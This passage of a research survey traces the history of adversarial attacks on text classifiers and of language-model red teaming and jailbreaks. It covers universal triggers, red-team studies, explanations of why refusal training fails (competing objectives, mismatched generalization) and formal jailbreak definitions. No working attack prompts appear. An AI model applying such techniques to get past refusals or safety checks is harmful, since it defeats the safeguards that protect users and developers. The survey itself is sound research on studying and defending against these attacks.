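Morris and colleagues checked whether TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues satisfied the constraints, as both were supposed to. Judges rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of 4, but TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered short reviews told them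 apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Jin and colleagues had reported much better results for TextFooler, with similarity scores of 0.91 for short reviews and 0.86 for entailment on a scale from 0 to 1. But they had asked readers whether the two texts were similar. Morris and colleagues suspect that people call two texts similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed.

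They then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its checks. Based on human ratings, they raised the minimum similarity between an old word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, and between whole texts to 0.98. They also added a grammar checker. The table shows the results against BERT.

| Test | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
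| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop came from the rule about individual words. Without it, success rates rose back to between 52.9% and 87.1%, while removing the grammar checker made almost no difference. Ebrahimi and colleagues had found the same trade-off in 2017 with their similarity rule for whole words. The "films" example is one of the examples the stricter attack found.

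The checks had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had seemed better than the genetic attack, but it accepted substitutes that were less similar to the original words. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same rules, the genetic one succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% with the loose rules, and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones), but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

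The experiment covered only synonym swaps, so an attack success rate of 10% does not show that BERT was robust in general. Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would perform on paraphrases that preserve meaning. The strict thresholds may also have excluded some valid examples.

### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers judge word substitutions from four attacks on BERT, including TextFooler. They showed workers one substitution at a time, either as a bare word pair or in a short stretch of text with the changed word highlighted, because they thought readers of two long documents would not bother to look for the differences. For TextFooler, only 24% of the substitutions shown in context scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means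 "somewhat agree" that the change preserves the meaning.

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was. If $q$ is the share of valid substitutions and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, the share of valid attacks is approximately

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. Averaged over the attacks in Hauser and colleagues' experiment, the estimated chance was about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE, which uses a language model to propose words that fit the context but may change the meaning. The formula treats substitutions as independent, which they are not, but Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates too high, if anything.

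They disagreed with Morris and colleagues about the remedy, because thresholds as high as 0.9 and 0.98 also discard many substitutions that people accept. But even when they required a word similarity of just 0.5 from BERT-Attack, another method that takes its candidates from a language model, its success rate on news stories fell from 79.4% to 20.7%.

In the same year, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked whether people could do better than the algorithms. They had 43 crowd workers change 170 film reviews one word at a time, with immediate feedback from a sentiment classifier. The workers had to preserve the meaning and the grammar, and could not add or delete words. They fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 86% in a practice round without those rules. Separate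 raters then judged the sentiment of the altered reviews, and only 58% of the successful ones had kept their original sentiment. The TextFooler algorithm fooled the classifier on 99.4% of the same reviews, and 93% of its successes kept their sentiment. People needed far fewer queries, averaging 10.9 per success compared with TextFooler's 515.

Hauser and colleagues found about 4% of TextFooler's successes valid, while Mozes and colleagues found 93%. The studies used different texts, but they differed more in what they counted as valid. Hauser and colleagues required each substitution to preserve the meaning, while Mozes and colleagues required only that the whole review keep its sentiment. In one review, TextFooler changed "dullest movies" to "neatest movies", which reverses the phrase. Raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because of everything else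 in it. The classifier labeled it positive, which is a real mistake even though the substitution did not preserve the meaning.

The largest human study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 film and business reviews. Each review was at most 50 words long and was either original or altered by one of nine attacks. In the main part of the survey, each participant read five original and five altered reviews without knowing which were which.

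| Texts | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers saw 28% of the altered texts as having changed class. Readers also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. TextFooler mostly kept the label, as Mozes and colleagues had found, whereas readers did little better than guessing the label of BAE's texts. Suspicion was high for every attack and rose with the number of altered words. The survey deliberately sampled light and heavy changes evenly, so texts straight from an attack might look more or less suspicious than these did.

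### What survived the filtering

Some good examples remain after people throw out the bad ones. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a test from such examples by attacking models on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They kept a text only if it fooled all three models used for the attacks, and they rejected word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the test if at least four agreed and their answer matched the original label.

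After filtering, no attack had a success rate above 11%. Wang and colleagues write that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled human readers, but their own breakdown suggests a lower figure. The automatic stage removed between 60% and 80% of the examples because they failed to fool the other models or changed too many words. Of those that reached human readers, between 30% and 50% passed.

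The remaining examples were hard for the models of the time. The new test also included distracting sentences and examples written by people. ELECTRA, a language model, averaged 93.2 on the ordinary tests and 41.7 on the new one. The best model's score fell from 92.7 to 60.9. In one example, a stray space in the word "huge" changed a model's prediction of whether a sentence answered a question about the Dutch Republic. Individual readers agreed with the majority label 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the task.

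This answers the claim that bad examples caused all the failures, but it does not show how often models fail, because Wang and colleagues selected most of the items for having already fooled similar models.

### Attacks without attackers

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that even an example that preserves the meaning perfectly may have nothing to do with security. They distinguished four uses of adversarial examples: exposing security problems, evaluating how a model handles varied input, explaining its decisions, and providing extra training data. In their view, most papers confused these uses, claiming to reveal security problems while testing tasks with little bearing on security, such as sentiment analysis and entailment.

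Chen and colleagues list four unrealistic features of such research:

- Most attacks rely on the model's confidence scores or gradients, but someone posting on a website sees only whether the post gets through.
- They try to make the changes hard to notice, which an abusive user has no reason to do.
- They send hundreds of queries for each text.
- They use thesauruses and language models, as if every attacker were an NLP expert. Security researchers had found that people who promote illicit goods online rely on simple tricks.

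The most common setting in the field assumes that an attacker has access to a model's confidence scores and nothing else. Real attackers usually have less access than this, and developers testing their own model have more, since they can look at its parameters. Chen and colleagues concluded that attacks in this setting may have limited value both for simulating real attacks and for helping developers test their models.

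They proposed that security research should put getting past the detector, keeping the harmful meaning, and using few queries ahead of keeping changes small and text fluent. They still saw some value in fluency, since spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally.

To test this, Chen and colleagues assembled ten datasets for five security tasks and trained a BERT detector on each. The attacks had access only to the detectors' decisions. Along with published methods, they tried their own simple method, which made crude edits that need no knowledge of NLP. The table gives success rates on five of the datasets, with the average number of queries in brackets.

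| Detection task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Simple edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news | 0.4% (1,294) | 7.0% (3,967) | 7.2% (300) |
| Computer-generated reviews | 18.2% (360) | 94.6% (401) | 97.2% (37) |
| Toxic comments | 12.5% (202) | 40.4% (451) | 64.2% (79) |
| Spam | 0.1% (682) | 1.4% (2,955) | 6.5% (57) |
| Sensitive information | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 84.5% (21) |

TextFooler did far worse here than on film reviews. The simple method usually matched or beat BERT-Attack with a fraction of the queries. It also kept more of the harmful meaning, which matters because an attacker gains little by getting an insult past a filter if an obscure word has replaced the insult. On toxic comments, human annotators gave the simple method's results 1.98 out of 2 for keeping the harmful meaning, compared with 0.87 for TextFooler and 0.35 for BERT-Attack.

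The simple method did less well on spam, where no attack got more than 6.5% of messages through. An older academic method, which changes letters instead of words, also did well on several tasks, and on a second set of toxic messages it succeeded more often than the simple edits. So published attacks had some use for security, but researchers had concentrated on the kind that suited it least. All the results come from one model, BERT.

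In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) had already drawn their alterations from changes found in text that people had written. They noted that researchers who designed earlier letter-changing attacks had generally assumed, without checking, that the meaning survived.

### Whether readers may notice

Dyrmishi and colleagues also wanted realistic attackers, but they came to nearly the opposite conclusion about visible changes. Fake news and phishing emails have to persuade a human reader after getting past the filter, and a phishing email full of awkward vocabulary fails to do that. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore wanted human perception to be a main criterion of an attack's success.

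The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different attackers. Someone who posts abuse wants readers to understand it and does not care if they notice odd spelling, while someone who posts a fake review needs readers to believe it. Morris and colleagues allowed for this difference by making non-suspicion optional, and Dyrmishi and colleagues ask researchers to say which system they have in mind and choose their criteria to match.

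Not everyone accepted that the answer depends on the attacker. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still requires that the changes be hard for people to notice. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, agree with Dyrmishi and colleagues on phishing and reviews, but they use a graded rating of suspicion instead of asking whether a text looks altered. Readers may take a missing letter for an ordinary typo, but "usa childish comedies" in place of "american teen comedies" is much harder to explain as an accident.

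### Measuring the model without an attacker

Researchers who only want to know how a model performs on varied input don't need to assume an attacker. Ribeiro and colleagues had treated failures on such input as bugs in 2018, and by 2021 several software toolkits could test a model on many kinds of altered text. Chen and colleagues made their case for realistic attackers in October 2022. NLP researchers could therefore choose to test for varied input or for realistic attacks before the release of ChatGPT that November made jailbreaks widely known.

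Much the same team worked out the second option in detail the following year. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, argued that research had concentrated on making attacks and defences stronger, and that a developer who wanted to know which of two models was more robust still had no standard way to find out. A single attack can't settle it, because a model that copes well with changed word endings may do badly on typos. They proposed eight dimensions:

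- for letters: typos, look-alike characters and phonetic spellings
- for words: synonyms, words that fit the context, and changed endings
- for sentences: different grammatical structure, and irrelevant text added at the end

For each dimension, they make at least 100 altered versions of every test sentence at each of several levels of change, and report two scores. The average score is the share of versions that the model gets right, and the worst-case score is the share of sentences for which it gets every version right. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, classified 95.3% of film-review sentences correctly. With typos in 5% of the characters, its average score was 90.1%, but its worst-case score was 35.5%. A user who makes a few typos would rarely notice a problem, but someone who kept trying different typos would usually find a version that the model got wrong.

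This design does not remove the problem of invalid examples. When the team had annotators check three existing attacks, only 20.0% to 31.5% of the altered texts were valid. They did not try to filter out the rest, because a similarity threshold can reject a harmless typo as easily as a changed meaning. Instead, they gave less weight to heavily altered text, which is more likely to be invalid. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ are the scores from the heaviest level of change to the lightest, the final score is $V_n$, where

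$$V_1 = \theta_1, \qquad V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the lightest level counts for half of the total, the next for a quarter, and so on. For RoBERTa's worst-case scores on typos, this gives

$$0.5 \times 35.5 + 0.25 \times 13.5 + 0.125 \times 2.1 + \dots \approx 21.4.$$

The weighting works better for some dimensions than others. At the lightest level, annotators accepted 96% of the successful typo examples but only 44% of the synonym ones. So half of the synonym score comes from a level where most of the apparent failures are not real. Chen and colleagues call their method an approximation and suggest that human validity ratings could serve as weights instead.

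The framework labels each dimension as applying to ordinary users, malicious users, or both. Typos have both labels, and the team measures them differently for each group, allowing at most one changed letter per word for ordinary users. Irrelevant added text is labeled only for malicious users, while synonyms, which most of the attacks in this dispute relied on, are labeled only for ordinary users.

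## From offensive chatbots to jailbreaks, 2019 to 2023

Nearly every attack in the dispute over valid changes started from an existing text and tried to make a model output a wrong label, but a jailbreak doesn't have to do either. Researchers dropped these two features separately, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and some of the first to do so worked in NLP.

### Triggers that work on any input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, asked whether one short piece of text could make a model fail on every input it was added to. They called such a text a universal trigger. Write $t$ for an ordinary input, $t_{adv}$ for the trigger placed in front of it, $\tilde{y}$ for the label the attacker wants and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. The attacker then looks for

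$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs from a dataset $\mathcal{T}$. If the average loss is low, the trigger usually produces the wanted label, no matter what text follows it. Wallace and colleagues had white-box access and searched with HotFlip's estimate, averaged over a batch of inputs.

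Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In an entailment task, adding a single word cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on sentence pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. The most effective words were strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, which showed that the models had learned a shortcut.

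Then they attacked GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. They tried to make it produce racist text. They chose a type of content as the target because GPT-2 doesn't assign labels, and a particular sentence wouldn't work because a good language model continues whatever the user has written. Of the 100 outputs they read after the trigger, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. With the same trigger, the figure was 58% for a version of GPT-2 three times as large. The subject matter alone did not explain these results, since only 2% of the outputs were explicitly racist when the input was just the trigger's word for an ethnic group.

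This attack already had two features of later jailbreaks, though it wasn't one itself because nobody had trained GPT-2 to refuse anything. First, there was no correct label to compare the output against, so somebody had to read it and decide whether the attack had worked. Second, as Wallace and colleagues pointed out, people with no access to the model and no expertise could use a trigger that someone else had found.

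The triggers were mostly nonsense, and the next step in NLP was to make them harder to detect. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that look natural to people. The attacks were again on classifiers, and none targeted a real-world system.

### What real attackers may submit

Whether an attack has to be inconspicuous depends on the attacker, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already tried to work out when it must be. Their paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, is mainly about images and security, not AI safety. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

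| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | No convincing one found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and human guards |
| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam, malware |
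| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

More than fifty recent papers on defences had assumed an attacker much like the one in the first row, who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service where this was the main threat. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, can change the video more than slightly, because viewers don't mind if the picture is oddly cropped. Similarly, knocking over a stop sign is easier than subtly altering it to confuse self-driving cars, which was a popular example in the literature.

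They also pointed out that an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences helped this attacker by making models slightly less accurate on ordinary inputs. To show how narrow the protection was, they tested the best available defence for a standard set of handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under its own rules. They drew a line across each picture at a random angle, and it took a median of six attempts to find an error.

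Ian Goodfellow, who had helped introduce the numerical bound, co-wrote the paper with Gilmer and colleagues. The paper explains that he and his colleagues had meant the bound as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones, which had not happened so far. Goodfellow added a note defending work on small changes as basic research. Four years later, Chen and colleagues would make much the same complaint about text that Gilmer and colleagues had made about images.

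### Paying people to get past a filter

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook (2019) studied the kind of attacker in the fourth row of the table, who wants to get offensive language past a filter and doesn't care how it is worded. They were thinking of internet trolls and of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that its developers shut down after users got it to produce offensive language.

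They started with a BERT classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowd workers then tried to write messages that they found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. "Offensive" meant unsuitable for a friendly conversation with someone you have just met online. Each worker could earn up to five points in a round, with two attempts at each point. After every round, the team added 1,000 of the successful messages to the training data, retrained the classifier and let the workers try again.

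| Round | Task | Average points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fool the original classifier | 4.56 |
| 2 | Fool it and the version retrained once | 2.56 |
| 3 | Fool it and the version retrained twice | 1.6 |
| 4 | Fool it and the version retrained three times, with replies in a conversation | 2.89 |

Requiring workers to fool two classifiers at once made little difference to these scores, because the retrained classifier caught almost everything the original caught. The fall from 4.56 to 1.6 is therefore good evidence that retraining helped against people who were still trying to fool the classifier. But scores rose again when workers could reply to an earlier message, which gave their words a context the classifier had never been trained on. For example, "do it" is harmless by itself but cruel as an answer to someone who asks about hurting themselves.

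To check that the adversarial setting mattered, Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with less than 3% of the adversarial messages, which relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. On the adversarial messages, a classifier trained on the ordinary ones had an F1 score of 41.8, while one trained on adversarial messages scored 67.6. The second classifier scored somewhat lower on the original Wikipedia comments, at 78.0 compared with 82.1.

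The failures in this experiment were still wrong labels. But the workers wrote their messages from scratch, so nobody had to judge whether an edit had preserved the meaning, which had been a major problem with synonym attacks. The workers only had to decide whether the message was offensive.

### Red teaming by models and by people

By 2022, attacks had shifted to the chatbot itself. Researchers called this red teaming, a term that *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces to 1960s US military simulations meant to anticipate Soviet threats.

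*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly from the AI company DeepMind, replaced the crowd workers with a language model. One model writes a question, the chatbot under test answers it, and a classifier labels the answer as offensive or not. The chatbot was a version of DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. Given only the beginning of a list of questions to ask someone, the question-writing model produced 500,000 different questions. The classifier labelled 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, as offensive.

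They then trained the question-writing model to provoke more of them. Let $p_r$ be the distribution of questions it writes, $p_t(y \mid x)$ the chatbot's distribution of replies $y$ to a question $x$, and $r(x, y)$ the classifier's verdict. Reinforcement learning adjusts the question writer to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r,\; y \sim p_t(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x, y) \right],$$

the average offensiveness of the replies. This raised the share of offensive replies to more than 40%. However, 78% of the questions now contained the same word, because the model had found one hypothetical question that worked and kept asking variations of it. A penalty for moving too far from the original style of question kept more variety at the price of fewer failures. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as provocative as those that paid people had written for an earlier dataset.

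The formula does not require $x$ to be close to any earlier text. The questions did have to be natural, because Perez and colleagues wanted failures that users might run into. They contrasted their questions with the arbitrary or unintelligible inputs that gradient searches like HotFlip and universal triggers produce. They also found problems unrelated to offensive language, including 1,709 replies in which the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. All of these counts depend on an automatic check, and a classifier can miss whole kinds of failure. A search that finds nothing is evidence of low risk only for questions like the ones it tried.

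In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic again used people to write the attacks, but on a larger scale. They paid 324 US crowd workers to talk with an AI assistant and try to make it "behave badly". At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Afterwards workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The study collected 38,961 attacks, compared with about 5,000 conversations in the earlier dataset.

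The workers did not know which of twelve models they were talking to. There were three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and four types:

- a plain language model
- the same model with example conversations in its input that showed it being helpful, honest and harmless
- a model that wrote 16 replies and offered only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

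The example conversations made no clear difference, although they had reduced toxic output in the team's earlier tests with fixed prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest the results may differ because fixed prompts are less adversarial than a person who can react to each answer. Choosing the best of 16 replies protected the assistant most, but apparently because the chosen replies tended to be evasive.

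The best-known finding is that the models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger. This is less certain than it sounds, because the trend appears in scores from the scoring model, and the assistants had been trained to get high scores from that kind of model. The workers' ratings show no clear trend with size.

People also disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale. Their agreement with each other and with the original worker had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised kappa to 0.49. Some conversations asked for dangerous technical instructions, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that the crowd workers could tell whether the answers were any good. These disagreements were about the output, whereas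 the earlier ones in NLP were about whether an altered input still had the same correct answer.

### When one failure is too many

Both teams wanted to find harmful behaviour before users did. Some safety researchers had the more demanding aim of preventing even one failure in all the time a system is in use. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a project of the safety organisation Redwood Research, considered future systems for which a single failure could be a catastrophe. A low average error rate is not enough for such systems. A failure might come from an attacker, but also from an unusual situation or a rare error that never came up in training.

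Ziegler and colleagues practised on a deliberately harmless stand-in task. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier had to reject every continuation in which a character got hurt. The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples and then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote examples by hand that fooled the classifier, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and contractors rewrote texts with a tool that highlighted the words most important to the classifier and suggested replacements. After each kind of attack, the team added the new failures to the training data. They name the work of Dinan and colleagues as the closest precedent.

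After this training, contractors took about twice as long to find a failure, with the average rising from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Their examples also became milder, with injuries that the text only implied. This was partly because the contractors weren't looking in the right places, since members of the research team found more blatant failures with the same tool.

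An ordinary test could not have measured this improvement. On 100,033 new examples, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. That rate is low, but it would still mean about 2,000 missed injuries in a hundred million outputs, and Ziegler and colleagues had deployments of that size in mind. An adversary can find in minutes the kind of failure that random sampling would turn up once in tens of thousands of examples.

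Carlini and colleagues connected this concern to chat models in 2023. Some researchers believe that sufficiently advanced language models could threaten human survival unless they are aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend. Carlini and colleagues write that if this is true, an attack that makes such a model misaligned even once would be devastating. The argument depends on this belief, since a chatbot that one user tricks into writing an insult does little harm. But it explains why some people treated fairly silly failures of early chatbots as a serious warning.

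### ChatGPT and the word "jailbreak"

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, attacks no longer came only from researchers and the people they paid. Users who ran into refusals looked for ways around them and posted what worked on social media. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that many academic studies drew on a public website where users shared jailbreaks. Developers changed their models in response, and users found new jailbreaks, much as spammers had once got around new filters.

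At least one developer had already met the problem. In their 2022 paper, Ganguli and colleagues mention that Anthropic's staff had found a successful type of attack, based on role play, that did not appear in tens of thousands of attempts by 324 paid crowd workers. The few people who found it did so informally and knew the model better than the crowd workers did. Role play became one of the most common kinds of public jailbreak.

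In July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, offered an explanation of why refusal training fails. They proposed two causes.

One is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a user can write a request so that refusing would go against the other two, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will then refuse. To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues changed the attacks so that they looked similar but no longer created the conflict, and the model stopped giving the harmful answers.

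The other is mismatched generalization. A model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller and less varied set of examples. It may therefore carry out a harmful request written in a form that it can interpret well but has never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using black-box access through a chat interface. They used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own red teaming, half of them adapted from the data of Ganguli and colleagues, and 317 new ones that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on all 32 red-teaming requests and on more than 96% of the requests overall. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Both results can be true, because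 a model can refuse far more requests as people normally phrase them and still answer when someone looks for a phrasing that works.

Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave an answer on the topic of the request. They did not grade the answers for accuracy, though they say many seemed informative. Their experiments support using the two explanations to construct attacks, but do not show that the explanations cover every jailbreak. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the explanations a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers do not understand the causes of jailbreaks well enough.

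If the explanations are right, making models larger will not solve the problem. Size does not remove a conflict between training aims, and a more capable model understands more forms of input, including some that refusal training may not have covered. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety measures have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise an attacker can use an ability that the model has and the safety measures lack.

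They also distinguished jailbreaks, which get a model to use an ability it has, from the adversarial examples of NLP, which make it commit an error. BERT failed on "Spotless performance by the actor" because it got the meaning wrong. A jailbroken chat model has usually understood the request, and if it had not, its answer would be of little use to the attacker. In the same month, another team used gradient methods from NLP to automate the search for jailbreaks.

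### The threat model in symbols

Wei and colleagues still defined an attack by its starting point. A user has a prompt $P$ that the model should refuse, submits a modified prompt $P'$, and succeeds if the model's reply answers $P$. Later definitions left out the original prompt. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), the task is to find any prompt for which a judge, a person or program that evaluates outputs, decides that the response fulfils a harmful goal $G$. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SelfDefend*, give a version that allows for chance. The attacker seeks

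$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{T}^{\star}} \; \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(P)} \left[ \mathrm{JUDGE}(R, G) = \mathrm{True} \right].$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the model's vocabulary and $\mathcal{T}^{\star}$ is the set of all sequences of tokens, so $P$ can be any text. $R$ is the model's response, which can vary because the model picks its tokens partly at random. JUDGE returns "True" if the response fulfils $G$. The supremum ("sup") is the highest probability of success that any prompt reaches or comes arbitrarily close to.

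Suppose a model never gives a certain harmful answer when a user asks plainly, but gives it 3% of the time after one rewording and 40% of the time after another. If these were the only three prompts, the worst-case rate would be 40%. The average of about 14% would be irrelevant, because an attacker can use the most effective prompt every time. With more prompts to try, the worst-case rate is at least 40%.

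The definition assumes that the attacker needs only black-box access, that the goal $G$ is fixed in advance, and that the judge is always right. The last assumption is the least realistic, given how often the reviewers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues disagreed.

A synonym attack on a classifier looks quite different in the same style of notation. It starts with a text $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly as $y$, and seeks

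$$x' \in S(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq y,$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of texts that mean the same as $x$.

The jailbreak formula has no original input, so it has no counterpart to the set $S(x)$, which NLP researchers had spent years trying to define. The formula constrains only the response, which has to fulfil $G$.

In practice, testers often bring back a starting prompt. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, testers submit a hazardous "seed prompt" unchanged, then submit a transformed version and check whether the model behaves less safely. The original is a baseline for measuring the effect of the attack, and the transformed prompt does not have to resemble it.

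A jailbreak prompt, unlike a fake review, does not have to look natural to a third party, because the person who writes it is also the one who wants the result. It can be absurd, enormously long or unreadable. The pirated boxing match described by Gilmer and colleagues is similar, since its audience is on the attacker's side. If the developer has added a guard model, the prompt has to get past that program too, but it still does not have to look innocent to a person.

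A test of perturbation robustness needs the correct label for each text. Here the goal $G$ is the same for all prompts. The property should hold for every input, so a single prompt that achieves $G$ shows that it does not hold.

Taken literally, though, "every input" is too broad, because it includes prompts that paste in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. Rando and colleagues point out that such prompts produce harmful output but reveal no new weakness, and that there is no agreed rule for which prompts to exclude.

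The formula also gives a perfect score to a model that refuses every request, because the attacker's probability of success is zero, even though nobody wants such a model. A sentiment classifier that gives every review the same label would be equally immune to perturbations, but its poor accuracy would be obvious immediately. The jailbreak formula has no term for correct or helpful answers, so testers have to measure separately how often a model refuses harmless requests.

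## Separate conferences, reference lists and publishing habits

Researchers who attacked classifiers and researchers who attacked chat models used some of the same techniques, and a few people did both. But the two groups mostly published in different places and had different habits about what to release and whom to warn. Nobody appears to have published a full study of how often they cite each other, so the evidence for a separation is patchy. It consists of rough counts of conference papers, a survey of publishing habits in NLP, the reference lists of individual papers, and a case in which two teams gave unrelated datasets the same name.

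### Where the papers appeared

NLP researchers publish mainly at conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), including EMNLP, NAACL and the annual ACL meeting. Machine-learning researchers favour NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and security researchers have their own conferences. Many papers also come out first, or only, as preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. Zou, Wang and colleagues released *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which automated the search for jailbreaks, as a preprint in July 2023.

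Many of the early attacks on text appeared at ACL conferences, including those by Jia and Liang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, and Alzantot and colleagues. Wei and colleagues presented their explanation of jailbreaks at NeurIPS, and Ganguli and colleagues released their red-teaming study as a preprint from Anthropic. But the division was never complete. Belinkov and Bisk presented their work on misspellings at ICLR, and Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler at AAAI, a general AI conference. Safety work also appeared at an ACL conference when Perez and colleagues presented DeepMind's work on red teaming at EMNLP in Abu Dhabi in December 2022. Chen and colleagues argued for more realistic attacks on classifiers at the same meeting.

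Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count, in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*. They took 11 widely cited NLP papers, including those on BERT and GPT-4, and found 223,078 works that cite them. Keeping only works with "secur", "attack" or "defen" in the title or abstract left 2,782 publications from 2020 to 2024, about 200 (7%) of them from ACL venues. The percentage is only a rough guide because the filter is coarse, it covers every kind of security research on language models, and some records had no reliable venue. Still, most of this literature appeared outside ACL venues.

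### Eighty papers on NLP security

Lent and colleagues made that count to check how well it matched a smaller sample they had examined paper by paper. They wanted to know whether NLP researchers who study attacks follow the ethical customs of cybersecurity, where researchers have long argued about how to publish a weakness without helping criminals.

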